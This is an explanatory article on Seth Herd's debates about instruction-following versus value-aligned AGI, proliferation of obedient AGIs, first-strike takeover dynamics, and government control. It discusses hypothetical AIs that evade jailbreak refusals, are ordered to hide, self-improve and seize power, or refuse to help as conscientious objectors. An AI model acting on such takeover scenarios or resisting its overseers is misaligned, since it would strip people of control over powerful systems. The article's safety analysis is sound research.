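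The list doesn't settle who the principal is either. Herd asks how an AGI would recognize its principal when impostors can fake a voice or a message, what it should do if the principal dies, and how it should handle contradictory orders from a group, but he has no good answers. Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) worry him more, because training that stresses obedience could make a model more willing to obey anyone. One reader objected that an AGI able to do research and outwit opponents wouldn't share the weaknesses of today's chatbots. Herd agreed that jailbreaks might stop being a problem, but thought they might persist because a language model would still produce the AGI's thoughts.

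In another thread, a commenter had pointed out a more basic weakness in using instructions to correct an instruction-following AI. An AI that puts earlier orders first will ignore a later order to change that rule. An AI that tries to follow as many orders as possible might arrange to receive trillions of easy ones. Herd admitted that he hadn't fully worked out which instructions should take precedence, and that he was relying on careful instructions to solve the problems with following instructions. They agreed that an AI whose goal was close enough to the right one would help people correct the remaining errors, but they did not agree on how close it would have to be.

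*Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, defends AI whose only goal is to obey the words and intent of its instructions. When Herd raised the coffee problem there in June 2025, the researcher found it far-fetched and replied that an obedient assistant would have the common sense not to kill its owner before fetching the coffee. Herd answered that an AGI would understand common sense, but that this doesn't ensure common sense will guide its reasoning. Herd had faced much the same objection in the shutdown thread, and it counts against his own hopes as well as the researcher's.

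### What he changed his mind about

The 2025 post revises Herd's position in three ways. He says that working through problems like the coffee example convinced him that instruction-following is harder than he first believed, though he still thinks it is probably easier than value alignment. He also thinks developers are even more likely to try it than he had expected. Finally, he accepts that it won't be the only goal. In 2024 he wanted obedience to be an AGI's sole motivation, but developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. He worries that an agent with mixed goals that can remember its own conclusions will change its alignment a little each time it decides how to resolve a conflict between those goals, and that nobody can easily predict where it will end up.

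Under that post, a commenter argued that misuse makes value alignment necessary sooner than Herd supposed. Refusal training gives a model something like a reflex, which jailbreakers already get around, and no list of forbidden acts could cover every harmful request a more capable AI might get. The commenter concluded that the AI would have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires understanding human values and applying them well.

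Herd granted most of this. He had imagined agents thinking through possible harms, but he hadn't considered that value alignment, because he assumed developers would rank instructions above morals. He now accepted that they might try a mixture, and that the moral part "could become dominant whether by accident or on purpose". He didn't rule out that value alignment could work, but he still expected it to go badly by default, because even a carefully worded goal, such as being good to everyone, can have sensible interpretations that its designers never intended.

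He has remained undecided since then. In January 2026, in the LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, he wrote of the choice between instruction-following and value alignment, "I still don't know the answer." He thought it depended mainly on how much one trusts human power structures and how much harm would come from getting human values slightly wrong. In June he wrote that the risk of many people controlling instruction-following AIs had shifted his hopes substantially back towards value alignment, although he still weakly believed that the problems with obedience were easier overall.

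### The forecast and developers' rules

OpenAI's rules fit Herd's forecast fairly well. *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the company's Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. Herd thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind both lean towards instruction-following, with "massive exceptions" for requests that their models must refuse.

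Anthropic takes a different approach with its model Claude. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company wants Claude to understand the reasons for its principles and use judgement in new situations, instead of mechanically following rules. Anthropic also trains for this, and reports that a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas cut its rate of misbehaviour to zero in a test where it faced such dilemmas while using tools on its own. This suggests that moral training can carry over to new settings, which is mildly encouraging for value alignment, but a test of a current model is weak evidence about an AGI that keeps learning.

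Anthropic hasn't given up on human control, however. The essay *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's request that Claude put "broad safety" above its other values for now, and objects that Claude may still act as a conscientious objector and refuse to help. Herd thinks the constitution aims mainly at value alignment but weakly prioritizes human control, and that Anthropic hasn't decided between the two.

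In the January 2026 thread, one commenter pointed out that if an AI has complicated values, its makers can't treat a failure to cooperate as a clear warning, because the AI may be able to justify it. Disobedience by an AI trained only to obey would be much harder to explain away. Other commenters preferred Anthropic's approach because an AI with morals of its own would be harder for a thief or a corrupt executive to misuse.

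The rules support only a weaker version of Herd's 2024 forecast. Developers want to keep control of their models, but none of these companies asks for obedience alone, and Anthropic gives moral judgement a much larger role than he expected.

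## The danger of many people controlling obedient AI

If developers make AGI obedient, much depends on whom it obeys. In May 2024, in the same post that recommended instruction-following, Herd warned that obedient AGIs might put power into more people's hands. He wrote that he wouldn't want to be a principal, someone whose instructions an AGI follows, because it would make him a target. That August he developed the worry into a full argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* and asked readers to convince him he was wrong. He wasn't sure he wanted to keep helping to solve alignment until he had a better idea of what would follow.

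### The argument

Herd begins with the forecast that the first AGIs will take orders, since the people in charge of them will want to keep control.

He then argues that nobody will perform a pivotal act, a decisive action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AGI. In a slow takeoff, the first AGI won't be powerful enough to do this cleanly, so its owners would have to disrupt rival projects by fairly conventional means and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the owners may not have the nerve to try. A government would be more likely to try, but its rivals would also be more likely to treat the attempt as an act of war.

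Without a pivotal act, more and more people will control AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities, including its ability to make further improvements. One commenter asked Herd to specify how capable of this the early AGIs would be. In his edited summary, Herd says only that they will have the ability soon.

Finally, Herd thinks whoever strikes first will probably win. Sooner or later, someone will tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Other controllers can foresee this, so even a peaceful one has a reason to strike first. He thinks the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

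### The prisoner's dilemma and the number of players

Herd compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players. The table shows a version with two controllers, A and B, using illustrative numbers that are not Herd's. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A strikes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

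If B waits, A gets 4 by striking and 3 by waiting. If B strikes, A gets 1 by striking and 0 by waiting. A does better by striking in either case, and so does B, so they both strike and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. When people play such a game repeatedly, they can punish a strike in the next round, which often deters striking. In Herd's scenario the winner takes over, so there is no next round in which to punish a strike.

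The table assumes that A would rather rule the world than share it. If both controllers would rather share, the 3s and 4s swap, and waiting becomes the better choice for anyone more than 50 percent sure that the other will wait too. It is harder to be that sure about a hundred strangers than about one rival.

The table also assumes that striking is safe for the attacker. In 2026 a philosophy teacher on LessWrong analyzed a similar decision, whether to build superintelligence at all. Suppose building it has a probability p of ending in doom, winning the race is worth W, and doom is a loss of D. If the other side waits, building is worth (1 − p)W − pD and waiting is worth zero, so waiting is better whenever pD is greater than (1 − p)W. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, waiting is better at any p above 10 percent. Solving alignment lowers p, which removes a selfish reason for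 restraint. Herd made a similar point to a commenter who thought that an AGI ruthless enough to destroy its owner's rivals would destroy its owner too. He wrote, "If I thought ordering an AGI to self-improve was suicidal, I'd be relieved."

A second illustration, also not Herd's, shows why the number of controllers matters even if most are peaceful. Suppose each controller has a 1 percent chance of attacking in any given year, independently of the others. With nine controllers, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9 percent, in one year and about 60 percent over ten years. With a hundred controllers, the chance in one year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Real controllers would react to each other, so the true figures could be higher if fear spreads, or lower if deterrence works.

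### The exchange with Matthew Barnett

Herd had already argued about this with Matthew Barnett in the comments on the May 2024 post. Barnett thought customers would decide what AI is for. They want help with their own projects, he argued, and few would buy a version of GPT-4 that spent its time on whatever was best for humanity. He expected an economy of many AIs that mostly serve people, rather than a single AGI that acts for the whole world. When someone called this pessimistic, Barnett answered that businesses already put their shareholders before humanity.

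Herd agreed about the customers and said he would be fine with such an economy if it were stable. But he thought it wouldn't take many self-improving AGIs for someone to tell theirs to take over the world before somebody else's did. He compared this to the nuclear standoff, but without the mutually assured destruction that keeps anyone from launching.

Barnett replied that an economy of AI services could include arbitrarily powerful ones, some of which would speed up the development of others. He guessed that Herd expected a single AGI to outpace the rest and take over. Barnett expected competition to continue indefinitely, though perhaps among larger organizations. He advised people to stop imagining a separate stage at which the first team to build AGI decides its values, and to think of future AI as today's commercial AI growing steadily more capable.

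Herd said this forecast required at least one of four beliefs:

- nobody would ever tell a powerful AI to take over the world;
- no such AI could succeed, even if it was willing to do terrible damage;
- only a limited number of people would control such AIs, and they would keep a stable balance of power forever; or
- "indefinitely" only means until really powerful AI spreads.

He also doubted that market forces would shape an AGI's values. A company could order its AGI to serve customers within certain limits, but the AGI would still answer to the company, or to a government that had taken charge of it.

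Barnett chose the second belief as the closest to his own. He wrote that technology has advanced for centuries without any single agent defeating all the others. Humans dominate other animals, he argued, but humanity isn't a unified agent, and it owes its position mostly to accumulated technology, which tends to spread through society. He added that even an AGI that could take over by force would probably do better to compromise, as a safer and more efficient way to achieve its goals.

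Herd accepted most of Barnett's case against the common takeover stories, including his view that AIs won't hold a collective grudge against people, but he disagreed about stability. He argued that people cooperate partly because they all have roughly the same abilities, whereas an AGI can add to its own. He compared this to chess in which one of the moves is to give your pieces new powers, and said the theory of ordinary chess wouldn't be much use in the new game. An AGI ordered to improve itself might therefore stay ahead of rivals that had not yet started. He noted that Paul Christiano's argument for slow takeoff concerns only the pace of self-improvement and doesn't rule it out. Herd later found that others had already raised the point in a separate thread of Barnett's, but he didn't think anyone there had really answered it.

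Herd is right that the historical record can't settle the matter, because no past competitor could rapidly improve its own intelligence. But every controller could have their AGI improve itself. If all the AGIs improve at similar rates, the competition that Barnett describes continues among more capable AGIs. An attacker gets ahead only if the others hold back or don't notice, so Herd's argument depends heavily on whether anyone could keep a self-improvement project secret.

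### Objections to the August post

One commenter saw a contradiction in the argument. If a first strike can defeat every rival for good, it is itself a pivotal act, so pivotal acts are evidently not that difficult. If they are too difficult, the attacker can't stop new AGIs from replacing its own. The reply was that an act can be difficult and still succeed. People may also put it off until only a bloodier version would work, and the person who finally does it may be the worst candidate. This removes the contradiction if attackers gain more than defenders as both sides' AGIs improve.

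Another commenter doubted that it would. Of the fields they knew, biotechnology came closest to giving attackers such an advantage, and they saw no reason to assume the same of every other field. Herd has argued elsewhere that destroying things is easier than protecting them from every possible attack. In a footnote to the post, he also cites Eli Tyre, who similarly argues that a war between AGIs would tend towards kinds of conflict that favour attackers or the more intelligent side and can be prepared with few resources or without attracting notice. On that view, an attacker needs to find only one such kind of conflict. However, Herd's argument depends on the attacker winning, and an attack can do enormous damage without leaving the attacker in charge.

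AI advisers might prevent the disaster. A commenter pointed out that every controller would have superhuman advice, and that a well-designed obedient AI would warn its owner if it foresaw that an order would end badly. Herd has similar hopes, despite Byrnes's doubt that honest AI would make its owners wiser. But if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, an honest adviser might have to tell its owner that striking first is the best move. Advisers would help more by finding agreements that each side can verify.

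People could also lose control peacefully. One reader thought that people would gradually hand more decisions to AIs as the AIs became capable of making them, until most of the important players in the economy were AIs. The reader's main doubt was that superintelligence might make humans irrelevant even sooner. *AI rights for human safety*, a legal article, argues that giving AIs rights would promote peace because both sides would gain more from trade than from war. In a discussion of the article, Herd raised a related problem, asking whether sufficiently capable AGIs with property rights wouldn't soon own all the property. One author called it a good question and pointed to a part of the article on whether AGIs would have a long-term interest in trading with people.

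The post says that the world has survived a nuclear standoff so far, "but with only nine participants to date". A commenter objected to the word "only", arguing that an aggressor faces a natural coalition of everyone who wants to survive, that this coalition grows with the number of players, and that real conflicts are almost never one-shot games. Herd conceded that nuclear deterrence might get stronger with more participants, and that the prisoner's dilemma isn't a perfect fit. But he thought the first person to attack others with a powerful AGI could be reasonably certain of surviving and prospering, while no nuclear power can be. He added that, past a certain level of capability, an AGI that can build its own factories doesn't need allies. He said that restoring mutually assured destruction might be a workable strategy, and that he hadn't thought of it before. He also allowed that universal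 surveillance might prevent hostile self-improvement indefinitely, if people were willing to live with it.

### What he added to the post

Two days after publishing, Herd edited his summary and said the changes came from the comments. He added "risky or bloody" to his description of a pivotal act as difficult, and he softened his claim that the first to attack wins to "probably wins".

He later made a bigger change by adding a fifth point. The danger now seemed so obvious to him that he thought the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before fully self-improving AGI spreads. This goes against one of his original premises, and a later heading in the post still says that the first AGI probably won't perform a pivotal act. The fifth point makes his argument more a reason to expect a few controllers to act early than a forecast of many controllers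 fighting.

Herd also added a conclusion saying that none of the commenters' suggestions seemed workable to him. He thinks humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligent AIs under a few different governments, "but not indefinitely", unless the AIs invent new ways to cooperate. He hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will find the danger impossible to ignore. They would declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development, share the benefits widely to win over other governments, and use their own AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Then they would use that AGI to solve value alignment and launch an AI that acts on good values without taking orders, before someone vicious seizes control.

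This plan is itself a fairly gentle pivotal act, and its success depends on the judgement of very few people. Herd asked for help working out how likely those people are to judge well.

### Governments and the race with China

If safety depends on keeping the number of controllers small, someone has to limit it, and Herd expects governments to do so. In a short post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argued that governments don't have to build AGI to control it, because they still have a monopoly on force. He thought takeoff would be slow enough for them to notice what was happening before AGI changed the balance of power.

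He was less sure in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, which he rushed out in March 2025, the day before a deadline for public comments on US AI policy. He still thought governments would probably pursue AGI and try to stop others from getting it. Existing US laws seemed to let the government take control of AGI as a military technology, and informal monitoring would be easy to start and could grow as AGI came closer. But he didn't know whether governments would act soon enough to slow its spread, or whether their involvement would be good for humanity. Some alignment researchers he had talked to were certain that governments would act in time, and others were certain they wouldn't.

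Later in 2025, in his post on the problems with instruction-following, Herd called early government control the only realistic way he could see to limit proliferation. He distinguished control from nationalization and suggested that the United States and China could agree to keep AGI from spreading. As a precedent, he cited US-Russian cooperation to slow the spread of nuclear weapons when their incentives were similar.

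His comments on a race with China are more cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that anyone who grasps the potential of AGI must conclude that it is a national security matter. Herd agreed with a critic that Aschenbrenner had not properly considered treating AGI as a threat to all of humanity, which might make cooperation with China possible. He was highly uncertain, but still thought Aschenbrenner was more likely than not to be right about the best course. He ranked the question as perhaps the second most pressing in the world, after technical alignment.

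In January 2025, on the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Herd wrote that China probably wasn't racing towards AGI yet but might start in response to American hostility. He wanted every call for a race to come with a promise to share the benefits with the world. He also warned against assuming that the US would stay ahead, since the Soviet Union had got nuclear weapons soon after the Americans by stealing their work. He thought a standoff between the two countries might be manageable if they took the right tone and prevented AGI from spreading further.

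These views are consistent if the US and China are the handful of controllers that Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while. But a race makes the agreement he wants harder to reach, because each side has a reason to hide its progress from the other.

### Models that anyone can download

If developers published an AGI's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, it would be harder to keep the number of controllers small. Developers can't recall released weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

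If AGI spreads in this way, the first groups to control it may have little time to agree on a moratorium or enforce one. Value alignment might not help much either. A commenter on the August post pointed out that people can easily retrain an open model that has good values into one that simply obeys them, with little loss of ability.

However, developers might stop publishing weights once the models become dangerous enough, and a person who downloads an AGI may not have the computing power to improve it much.
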